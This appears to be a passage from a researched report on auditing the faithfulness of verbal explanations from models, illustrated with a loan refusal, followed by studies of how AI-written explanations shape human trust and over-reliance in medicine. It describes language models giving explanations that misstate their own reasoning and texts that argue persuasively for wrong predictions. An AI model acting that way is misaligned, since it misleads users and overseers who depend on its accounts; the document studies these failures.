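The sentence doesn't number its reasons, so the auditor ranks them in the order they appear. The sentence also implies that the two inputs it leaves out mattered less. "High" and "low" are relative, so the auditor has to choose a comparison, and the obvious choice is the average applicant.

### Recovery

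In a recovery test, someone who has seen only the text writes down the direction and order of the inputs, and the auditor compares this list with the calculated contributions. The narrative checkers automate this. Two simple scores are:

direction score = named inputs with the right direction / all named inputs

coverage = adverse contributions correctly named / all adverse contributions

Compared with the average applicant, credit use added 1.5 to the log-odds and income subtracted 0.4, so one of the two directions stated in the sentence is correct. Its coverage is 1.5 out of 2.8, or 54%, because it omits the late payments and the short credit history. A sentence naming credit use and late payments would score 100% for direction and 82% for coverage.

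If the lender had compared her with the best attainable values, income would have added 2.64, and the claim about low income would have had the direction of the effect right. So the explanation has to state what she is being compared with. "Your income is lower than that of our lowest-risk applicants" could be true, but "your income is lower than average" is false.

Recovery assumes the calculated contributions are correct, so it cannot detect a mistake in them. It also can't be used when a language model makes the decision itself, because there are no calculated contributions to compare with. For that case, Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a substitute called CC-SHAP in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023). It calculates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer, does the same for the explanation, and measures how similar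 the two patterns are. But a model could draw on the right figure and still misdescribe it, for example by calling high credit use low.

### Intervention

An intervention test changes the inputs and runs the model again. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses two measures that DeYoung and colleagues introduced:

comprehensiveness = share of cases in which removing the cited inputs changes the decision

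sufficiency = share of cases in which keeping only the cited inputs preserves the decision

The loan model can't run without an income, so instead of removing an input, the auditor replaces it with its average value. If the explanation of this refusal is good, the model should approve the application in the middle column below and refuse it in the last.

| Reasons given | Cited inputs set to average | All other inputs set to average |
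|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 25%, approved | 38%, refused |
| Credit use and income | 33%, refused | 29%, approved |
| Credit use and late payments | 13%, approved | 57%, refused |

An explanation that cites only the applicant's credit use passes both tests. Cutting her credit use just to 43% would reverse the decision. Adding "low income" makes the explanation fail both. She earns more than average, so giving her an average income would raise her estimate from 60% to 69%.

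A careless auditor could still accept the claim that her income was low, because raising it to 86,000 would also reverse the decision. That result would show that income matters to the model, but not that hers was low. The auditor should therefore choose which income to compare hers with before running the test.

The inputs the sentence leaves out need testing too. Without the late payments, the estimate would be 35%, and with an 8-year credit history it would be 48%, so neither change alone gets her the loan. Both changes together lower it to 25%, which would get her the loan. An auditor who changed one uncited input at a time would miss that the omitted reasons were together enough to decide the case.

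#### Inserting words

Free text has no average value to substitute, so Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues insert words instead in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). If an insertion changes the model's prediction, the new explanation should include at least one of the inserted words. In one example, a model was given a description of a musician in a black suit and the sentence "A tall person in a suit". It predicted that the description neither implied nor contradicted the sentence. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the prediction changed to "contradiction", with the explanation "A man is not a tall person." The explanation didn't mention "blue", although adding that word had changed the prediction.

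The researchers searched for such failures in three data sets. For the design with the most failures on each data set, they found a failure in 37%, 52% and 59% of the test cases, respectively. These figures don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful, because the search tried many insertions per case and counted the case if any one of them produced a failure.

Atanasova and colleagues also tested whether an explanation was sufficient to produce the same prediction by building a new input from the explanation alone. On a common-sense task, the model's prediction changed for up to 40% of explanations.

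A model can pass the insertion test by repeating its entire input, as Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out. A lender could do much the same by listing all four inputs in every letter. The test also ignores how far a prediction moves. A change from 49% to 51% counts because it reverses the answer, while a change from 1% to 49% does not. Their version measures the whole shift in the model's probabilities:

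shift = ½ × Σ |probability of each outcome before − probability after|

The score is the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. For the applicant, replacing her late payments with the average moves the estimate from 60% to 40%, a shift of 0.20, although the lender would still refuse her. Replacing her credit use gives a shift of 0.35. Explanations score well if they mention inputs that cause large shifts and leave out those that cause small ones.

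The newer test gave a different result for the largest Llama 2 model. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the model's explanations omitted only 24% of the words that had changed its answer, its best result on the older test. But the correlation was only 0.08, because the explanations repeated much of the question and mentioned unimportant words almost as often as important ones.

Some companies don't disclose their models' probabilities, which the full score uses. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) found that a simpler correlation, using only whether the answer changed, accounted for 92% of the variation in that score. They also found that correlation can favour short explanations, because few inserted words change an answer and a long explanation mentions many that had no effect. To correct for this, they request explanations of several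 lengths and compare how often these mention influential and uninfluential words. The resulting score runs from 0.5, for explanations that give no information about which words mattered, to 1.

All these versions rely on matching words, so an explanation that says "the colour is irrelevant" counts as mentioning the colour. They also insert only one word or phrase at a time. If the input already contains a sufficient reason, adding another barely changes the decision, so the new reason is scored as unimportant even if the model relies on it as much as the first.

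### Prediction

An explanation of one decision should help people predict others. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability, a term from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). The auditor can test it as Mayne and colleagues did, by having an observer predict the model's decision on a similar record with and without the explanation.

A reader told that the applicant was refused for high credit use and low income would also expect a refusal for someone with the same credit use and income who differs in only two inputs, having no late payments and an 8-year credit history. The model puts that person at 25%, so the lender would approve the loan, and the explanation would have misled the reader.

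The observer has to predict the model's decision, even when that decision is wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would learn when to ignore the model, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached its answers.

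#### When the explanation gives away the answer

Some tests ask the observer to predict the decision that the explanation is about. "She is too great a risk" would then produce a perfect score without giving a reason. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, correct for this by having the observer make three predictions: from the record alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough, they classify it as leaking the answer. They then calculate the improvement separately for the two groups and average the results:

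adjusted score = ½ × (improvement for leaking explanations + improvement for the rest)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the decision. The observer gets 56 of these right from the record alone and 72 with the explanation, an improvement of 20 percentage points. The observer gets 12 of the other 20 right either way. The overall improvement is 16 points, but the adjusted score is 10, the average of the two groups' improvements (20 and 0).

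By this method, explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one data set and 97% in another. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) notes that this is a problem for the correction. If 97 of 100 explanations leak, the other three account for half the score. Mayne and colleagues avoid most of this problem by telling the observer the original decision in both conditions and asking about a different record.

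The new record also has to be close to the original. Mayne and colleagues cite an earlier example where it is not. A model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. An observer then has to predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That answer depends on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which there was no reason to include in the explanation.

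### Stability

In a stability test, the auditor produces the explanation several times for the same case and for nearly identical ones. One simple score is the number of reasons two explanations share, divided by the number that appear in either. If one explanation lists credit use and late payments and another lists credit use and credit history, the score is 1/3.

The loan model's contributions are the same on every run, so any variation comes from whatever writes the letter. When a language model makes the decision, the decision can vary too. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to measure this effect. Qwen3-32B's explanations gave 36% of the possible improvement in predicting its answers, while always knowing its most likely answer would have given 78%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 35% and 91%. Random variation therefore explains some, but not most, of the shortfall.

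Comparing similar cases is harder. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) cites Ju and colleagues' warning against assuming that faithful explanations of similar inputs must be similar. If a model adds a large penalty for the third late payment, applicants with two and three late payments should get different reasons. The auditor can allow for this by recalculating the contributions for both cases and counting only changes in the text that the contributions don't explain.

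*Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes a related check that measures whether explanations stay the same when developers change the model's configuration. The results also need careful interpretation, because the explainer trained on loan officers' notes would pass by giving the same reason for two loan models that worked differently.

### What recent models score

Van den Bulck and colleagues found that recovery scores are high when a good language model only has to put a calculation into words. Scores are much lower for language models that explain their own decisions. The table gives the share of the possible improvement in prediction that Mayne and colleagues measured for the top three models in each of five families. Most of these models were released in 2025.

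| Family | With the model's own explanation | With another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

The improvement depended far more on the subject of the decision than on the model family. Averaged over all the models tested, it was 43% for predictions of diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas about a self-driving car, so a lender can't rely on a score from another task. The share of explanations that misled all five observers was 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

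Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran an intervention test in which the model writes its own altered case. It classifies a text, edits the text as little as possible to change its own answer, and then classifies the edited version. The score is the share of edits that work:

flip rate = edited texts that receive a different answer / all edited texts

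Among ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, each doubling in size went with an increase of about 12 percentage points. When the researchers had the models name the key evidence before editing, the explanations became more plausible, because the edits more closely matched the passages people marked as important, but less faithful, because the edits reversed the answer less often.

Siegel and colleagues also found, in a 2025 study of 75 models, that larger models gave more faithful explanations. But Mayne and colleagues found that faithfulness rose clearly with size only in the Qwen 3 family. The rise was weaker in Gemma 3, and they found none among the commercial models. A lender choosing between large commercial models therefore has little reason to expect the more powerful one to give more faithful explanations.

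### How far the tests agree

The tests often disagree, even when meant to measure the same thing. In the 2025 study by Siegel and colleagues, results on the original insertion test explained only 9% of the variation in results on the probability version, although both tests inserted the same words.

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) scored language models' self-explanations with two published methods. One averages three checks, including whether the model detects that key words are missing. The other rewrites the explanation to support a different answer, shows the new version to the model, and counts the original as faithful if the model switches answers. The two methods gave conflicting results for about half the explanations.

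Some of that conflict came from the study's design, because the researchers counted only the top-scoring quarter as faithful under the first method. If the second method had passed 60%, the two would have disagreed on at least 35%. The second method would also pass a model whose answers simply followed whatever explanation it was given. Still, Dhaini and colleagues are right to advise against treating any one score as the truth.

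To find out which tests work, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposed diagnosticity, a measure of how often a test scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, applied this measure to explanations in words by changing the information models relied on. For example, they might alter one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer that she is not a singer, but "she is a researcher" is a faithful explanation only for the first.

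diagnosticity = pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher / all pairs

The seven tests, including word insertion and prediction, often did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Tests that gave graded scores did better than those that only passed or failed an explanation. The main experiments supplied the altered facts in the prompt and used explanations written to match, so their results depend on the assumption that each model reasoned from its new fact. Even so, a good score on one of these tests is weak evidence that a particular free-text explanation is faithful.

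The lender is in a better position because it can calculate the loan model's contributions exactly. It can write 100 accurate letters and another 100 that each contain one deliberate error, such as reversing the direction of a contribution, then count how many of the faulty letters its tests catch.

### Objections to the tests

Altered inputs may be unlike any the model receives in practice. In a 2025 study by Siegel and colleagues, for example, inserting "greyish" before "building" made a model conclude that a man was outdoors. An explanation that omits the word is incomplete, but the omission may reveal little about the model's explanations of ordinary sentences. To make the changes more natural, Siegel and colleagues kept only the most natural 5% of their insertions, and *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used a language model to write 20 coherent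 insertions for each case.

Mayne and colleagues go further by using only real records. A lender with thousands of past applications could do the same, although unusual applicants may have no close match. The objection to altered cases is weaker when the explanation states a counterfactual. If the lender's letter tells an applicant that they would have been approved at 43% credit use, the auditor has to test that altered case because the claim is about exactly that case.

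Parcalabescu and Frank object more fundamentally that many of these tests measure whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other, not how the model works. Siegel and colleagues suggest that a model trained to give explanations people find plausible might appear faithful just because it happens to solve the problem in the most natural way. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an inserted word might affect the model's answer indirectly, by drawing its attention to something else in the text.

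How to test an explanation depends on whether it describes the effect of an input or a process inside the model. "Your credit use raised our estimate" describes how an input affects the output, so the right test is to change the input. "I weighed your income against your debts" describes an internal process, and none of the four tests can establish that it took place. A lender that uses a language model to make decisions should give only explanations of the first kind, or support the second kind with evidence from inside the network.

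A language model acting as judge may also give higher scores to fluent writing. Some of these judges check whether each step of the reasoning is sound, but even if it is, the model may have reached its answer another way. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), 185 of 790 correct answers came with reasoning classed as unfaithful. Using human judges doesn't solve the problem, because they too can judge only whether the reasoning is plausible.

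It is safer to have the language model only extract the claims, as He and Martens do, but extraction can also fail. When Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to detect whether an explanation really relied on a word, early results suggested that this would introduce its own errors, which is another reason to check a sample by hand.

### What to log and what should block release

For every decision, the lender should keep the inputs as the model received them, the model's version, the estimate, the limit, the reference case and the contributions. It should also keep the final letter, the extracted claims, the result of each test, and the version of any template, prompt or language model it used. The log should include rejected drafts, because if a letter passed only on the fifth attempt, the writer may have fixed the error or may have found wording that the checker misreads.

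A letter should not go out if it contains any of these faults:

- a wrong value or a wrong direction
- an input that the model doesn't use
- a word such as "high" or "low" with no stated comparison
- a counterfactual that fails when the lender runs it
- the omission of a principal reason

The sentence about high credit use and low income gives the wrong direction for income compared with the average applicant, states no comparison, and omits the late payments.

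Prediction and stability results describe many letters rather than one, so poor results are a reason to stop using the system that writes the letters. The lender should set the acceptable error rate before it sees the results and repeat the tests whenever it changes the loan model, the prompt or the language model. It should also break the failures down by input. In one of the medical data sets that Mayne and colleagues used, explanations were 1.8 times as likely to mislead every observer when the two records differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. An overall average would have hidden this difference.

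The size of the sample limits what the lender can conclude. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen letters and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a lender that sends 10,000 refusals a year would give up to 100 people a false reason.

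## How verbal explanations affect trust and reliance

An explanation can match the model perfectly and still lead people to worse decisions. The tests described so far measure that match, but not how people use the explanations. A loan officer might check the stated reasons against the applicant's file, or he might become more willing to accept whatever the model advises.

### Trust and reliance

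Trust is what people report believing about a model, and reliance is what they do with its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, similarly describes trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. The two can differ. An officer who distrusts the loan model may still follow it because his manager wants a written reason for every exception. Another may give the model the highest rating in a survey but overrule it whenever he likes an applicant.

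Neither measure shows whether people follow the model at the right times. Raees and Papangelis call the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and to act accordingly, "appropriate reliance". Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

Suppose the lender tests its officers on 100 old loans whose outcomes it knows. The model predicts whether each borrower repaid or defaulted, and it is right about 80 of them. The officers see some predictions alone and others with a paragraph of explanation. Scaled to 100 loans each, the results are:

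| | Prediction alone | Prediction and text |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 80) | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| All advice accepted | 70 | 88 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 76 |

With the text, the officers made six more correct decisions, but they became worse at catching errors, accepting 80% of the wrong advice instead of 50%. Their accuracy improved only because they accepted the model's advice more often and the model is usually right. The lender might wrongly conclude that the text helped them judge the advice.

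Whether the bet pays depends on the model's accuracy:

correct decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Here p is the share of advice that is right, a is the share of right advice that people accept, and b is the share of wrong advice they accept. The text raised a from 0.75 to 0.90 and b from 0.50 to 0.80. The text therefore helps on average only if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the model were right half the time, the text would lower the officers' accuracy from 62.5% to 55%.

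The formula assumes there are only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right one. But a doctor choosing among hundreds of diseases can reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one.

Agreement with a model also doesn't prove that the model influenced anyone. An officer who would have refused the applicant anyway has not relied on the 60% estimate. Researchers can test for influence by asking for a decision before the advice and again afterwards, and most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a multi-step procedure like this.

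### Ratings of understanding and trust

Ratings are much easier to collect than decisions. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people explanation charts for seven models, which predicted outcomes such as credit risk, heart attacks and defects in circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart twice, once alone and once beside a text that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol had written from an image of the chart and some background on the predictive model. About half saw the versions with text first.

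After each chart, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction. With the text, average understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings rose for all seven models, though the rise in trust for one model could have been due to chance. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most. In an earlier round with 63 other people and text written by the older GPT-4o, understanding rose by 0.43 and trust by 0.30.

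The text increased trust, and the rise in understanding accounted statistically for nearly all of that increase. Truss and colleagues suggest that the text may have helped people understand the charts, or may have sounded logical enough to create an "illusion" of understanding. They didn't test what people had understood or whether people would have followed a wrong prediction, so their ratings can't show which explanation is right or whether the trust was warranted.

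Some of the trust may have come from reported gains in accuracy rather than from explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy from the studies that supplied the charts. In its text about circuit boards, it wrote that heat maps had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. That chart had the largest rise in understanding and one of the two largest rises in trust. A plain statement that the tool works might have had much the same effect.

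People may also respond more to the form of an explanation than to its content. A placebic explanation looks like a reason but contains no information, such as "We refused you because our assessment of your application led to a refusal." *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) found that such explanations could produce levels of trust similar to real ones. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) cites the study as evidence that explanations can raise people's confidence in a model unreasonably.

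In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists, too, reported more trust in a system and more confidence in their own diagnoses when its predictions came with explanations. This would be good if the extra confidence went mainly to correct diagnoses, but an average rating can't show whether it did.

### Text and heat maps on chest X-rays

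Kayser and colleagues measured both what people preferred and what they did. In their study, 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but did not specialise in it each judged 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The researchers chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right.

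Participants saw 20 suggestions in each of four formats: no explanation, a saliency map, text, and text with a map. A saliency map is a heat map over the image that marks the regions that most affected the prediction. The text came from a network trained on explanations in radiology reports. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but the same classifier made all the suggestions.

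Participants clearly preferred text. When they ranked the four formats from 1 (best) to 4, text alone averaged 1.85, text with a map 2.05, no explanation 2.98 and a map alone 3.11. They also thought the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate.

Across all 80 cases, the format did not significantly affect participants' accuracy. But when the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy with text alone, their favourite format, was 7.3 percentage points lower than with text and a map, and 6.2 points lower than with a map alone.

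Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. When the suggestion was wrong but the explanation was fairly accurate, participants agreed with the AI 10.1 points more often than they did without an explanation. For example, an explanation can correctly describe a cloudy area in the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. A reader who finds that area on the X-ray may take it as confirmation of the whole suggestion.

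When the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, however, participants were about 6 points more accurate with text alone than with either of the other explanations, because a faulty text was less likely than a faulty map to make them reject the suggestion. The quality of the explanation mattered less to them when it came in words. When the AI was wrong, a bad map often helped them notice.

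Text worked best together with a map. When good explanations accompanied right suggestions and poor ones accompanied wrong suggestions, participants who saw both text and a map were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation. Text alone gave no such benefit. Participants took an average of 43 seconds to decide with text and 36 seconds without any explanation.

Kayser and colleagues conclude that text alone leads to over-reliance. Their evidence supports adding a map to the text more strongly than removing the text, because the significant differences across all wrong suggestions were between text alone and the two formats with maps. They report more agreement with wrong suggestions for text alone than for no explanation only where the text was relatively accurate.

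### Lay people and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much expertise matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* gives the same main figures, rounded, for the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without AI advice, which was correct for 10 and wrong for 2. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four advice formats. One showed only the model's prediction and how confident it was. The other three added either a heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or text written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images.

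Without the advice, people were right 69.7% of the time. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, once they had it.

| Format | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

In the table, the more a format helped people when the AI was right, the more it harmed them when the AI was wrong. The formats seem to differ in how strongly they lead people to accept the AI's answer rather than in how well they help people judge it.

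The overall figures favour text because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, text would improve average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, though people might grow more cautious with an AI that made obvious mistakes. The overall differences between formats were too small to be statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that, compared with the prediction alone, text made people's accuracy depend more on whether the AI was right.

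One of the wrong predictions shows how the text misled people. The AI called a harmless but unusual mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Doctors look for asymmetry, among other signs, and the mole may well have looked uneven to a lay reader, who could not judge whether it was uneven enough to matter. Xu and colleagues found that the text rarely described signs of disease that were absent. More often it cited real criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly.

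Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article on the study, that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have led GPT-4V to sound confident, so different wording might have done less harm.

#### Did the doctors resist?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had a harder task. They saw photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. The doctors' first answer was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 points when they used it.

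The doctors' accuracy improved least with text explanations, rising by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 when they saw only the AI's prediction, though this difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed in any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors use their own knowledge to resist the AI's errors.

The doctors may have resisted the AI's wrong advice, but accuracy is a poor test of that here. When doctors are right only about one time in nine, their accuracy can't fall much. If a doctor replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, she has relied on bad advice, but her score doesn't change. The researchers would have to report how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis to show whether they resisted it.

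Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task. The researchers called people deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was also right. After adjusting for other differences, they found the share of deferential people was about 7 percentage points higher among the students than among the doctors. This comparison is imperfect, because someone who knows little dermatology would probably get the cases the AI missed wrong even without its advice. It suggests that expertise offers some protection, but it doesn't show how much.

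The protection also depended on whether doctors made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. When they saw the advice first, the share of deferential doctors rose by 19 percentage points in the group that read text, the largest increase for any format.

Text explanations had one advantage for the doctors, whose confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI, and the benefit remained when the AI was wrong. This could matter in practice even if the first diagnosis is no better, because a doctor who is unsure can order a test or ask a colleague. For lay people, text made confidence a worse guide when the AI was wrong.

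### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The most favourable evidence comes from a study of specialists, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The participants were 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real patients from a short written description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three each received a different kind of output from GPT-4: its standard answer, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step explanation of a single diagnosis.

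Radiologists who read the step-by-step explanations were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who received the standard answer, but this advantage is much less certain because its interval, 0.3 to 14.2, nearly reaches zero. When the researchers controlled for differences between the radiologists, such as experience and computer skills, the second difference barely changed, to 7.0 points, but its interval then included zero.

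The standard answers averaged 63 words and included some explanation, though the researchers describe them as having none. For a patient with a mass behind one eye, the standard answer described the scan, listed signs that cancer had spread, and concluded that the cancer had probably started in the eye. The step-by-step answers averaged 189 words. The 7.2 points therefore mostly measure the benefit of a longer explanation over a shorter one, not the benefit of having an explanation at all.

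GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step:

| | Standard answer | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's diagnoses that were right | 75% | 80% |
| Right diagnosis followed, correct explanation | 90.1% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis followed, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis followed, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 30.4% |

With 20 patients, the difference between 75% and 80% is one patient. If every radiologist with the standard answer misdiagnosed that patient and every radiologist with the step-by-step answer got it right, that patient alone would produce a 5-point gap. The real effect was probably smaller, since some radiologists would have found the right diagnosis anyway, but it could still account for a good part of the 7.2 points.

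The researchers tried to remove this difference in two ways. When they controlled statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct, the step-by-step group still did better. When they looked only at patients for whom GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step group's accuracy was 94.0% and the standard-answer group's was 89.6%, but the format had no significant effect. The second analysis is cleaner, but it leaves out many of the patients for whom the advice could have made a difference.

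The table gives only limited support to Spitzer and colleagues' view that the step-by-step explanation helped radiologists check the diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses just as often with the step-by-step explanation as with the standard answer. The largest difference was that they more often accepted a right diagnosis whose explanation was wrong, which careful checking of the explanation would not produce.

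Persuasion alone does not explain the results well either, because a more persuasive text should also have led them to accept more wrong diagnoses. Some of these percentages are based on very few patients. For example, only four of the step-by-step diagnoses were wrong. The patients also differ between columns.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups, so a radiologist would usually have gained by accepting its diagnosis. But the list of five diagnoses led to much more over-reliance. Radiologists who saw it adopted its first entry in 63% to 80% of the cases where that entry was wrong, and they were only 2.5 points more accurate than the group without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

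Another study of specialists found a benefit from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with both predictions and explanations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for cancers and for harmless moles. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

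### Why the results differ

The three main studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they compared text with different things.

| Study | Readers | Advice that was right | Text compared with | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayser and colleagues | Doctors and medical students, not radiologists | 70% | No explanation, a heat map, text and map | Network trained on radiology reports |
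| Xu and colleagues, first experiment | Lay people | 83% | Prediction only, heat map, similar photographs | GPT-4V |
| Xu and colleagues, second experiment | Primary care doctors | About 79% | Prediction only, heat map, similar photographs | GPT-4V |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists | 75–80% for one diagnosis | No AI, a shorter text, a list of diagnoses | GPT-4 |

Expertise is probably the most important difference. The lay people were misled most and the radiologists gained most, with the doctors somewhere in between. But participants in the chest X-ray study accepted more wrong suggestions with text than with a map, despite their medical training. Knowing the particular task well enough to have an opinion before reading the explanation seems to matter more. There is little research on such people, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices.

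The readers also differed in what they could check. The radiologists had a written description of the patient, and much of GPT-4's reasoning referred to facts in it. They could confirm those facts at a glance and use their training to judge whether the conclusion followed. A lay person told that a mole is asymmetrical has no such training to judge the claim by. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people's reliance depends more on whether they can verify a claim than on whether they receive an explanation.

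In their own experiment, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Verbal explanations made people more willing to accept its advice, whether or not the advice was right. Because most of the advice was right, their decisions still became more accurate on average, as the lay people's decisions about moles did.

Mishra and colleagues found that another kind of reassurance had a similar effect. Some participants could see that the system's assessment of a car's photographs agreed with its assessment of the car's specifications. These participants accepted its advice more often, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the system was right equally often whether or not the two assessments agreed.

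The accuracy of the advice explains less of the conflict, because it was fairly similar in all these studies. But when 83% of the advice is right, an explanation that makes people accept all of it more readily will usually raise their average score, so reporting only the average can make persuasion look like better judgement. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but explanations added nothing on average. That could mean that explanations have no effect, or that they help when the advice is right and do equal harm when it is wrong.

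The language models were also old. GPT-4 and GPT-4V are several generations behind the GPT-5.6 Sol that Truss and colleagues used, and the network in the chest X-ray study was a much smaller special-purpose model. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so people will receive wrong advice less often. But a reader who rarely sees an error may stop looking for one, and a newer model may argue for a wrong answer more convincingly. The experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol measured only ratings, so it doesn't show whether people overall accept wrong advice more or less often with newer models.

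For the lender, where the text came from may matter more than the model's age. In the skin experiments, GPT-4V had the photograph and a separate image model's prediction, and it looked for features that supported the prediction. Its text therefore justified the prediction rather than explaining how the image model reached it. When the prediction was wrong, GPT-4V still made the best case it could for it, so it is not surprising that people found the text hard to resist.

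A text based on calculations of how much each input contributed might have a different effect. It has to name the inputs that influenced the model even when they are poor reasons, which can alert the reader. Learning that the wolf classifier had relied on snow would help people reject its answer, whereas a sentence about pointed ears would not. Of these studies, only the one by Truss and colleagues based its text on charts of such calculations, and nobody in it had to decide whether to follow a prediction.

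The loan officer is in some ways better placed to judge the explanation than the lay people looking at moles. He can confirm from the file that the applicant has paid late twice, and he has his own experience of such borrowers. But he can't tell from the file how much the late payments affected the 60% estimate, or whether the estimate is right. He could make the same mistake as the doctors who saw the cloudy area on the X-ray and accepted the wrong diagnosis.

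### An experiment that would settle the question

To separate these causes, researchers would have to give every group the same advice. They could record the model's predictions first and only then produce the explanations, so that no format came with more accurate predictions than another. Readers would give their own answer, see the prediction, and answer again. One group would see only the prediction, and the others would also see one of these texts:

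- an account of the inputs that a calculation showed to matter
- an argument for the prediction by a language model that had not seen the calculation
- a placebic text of the same length

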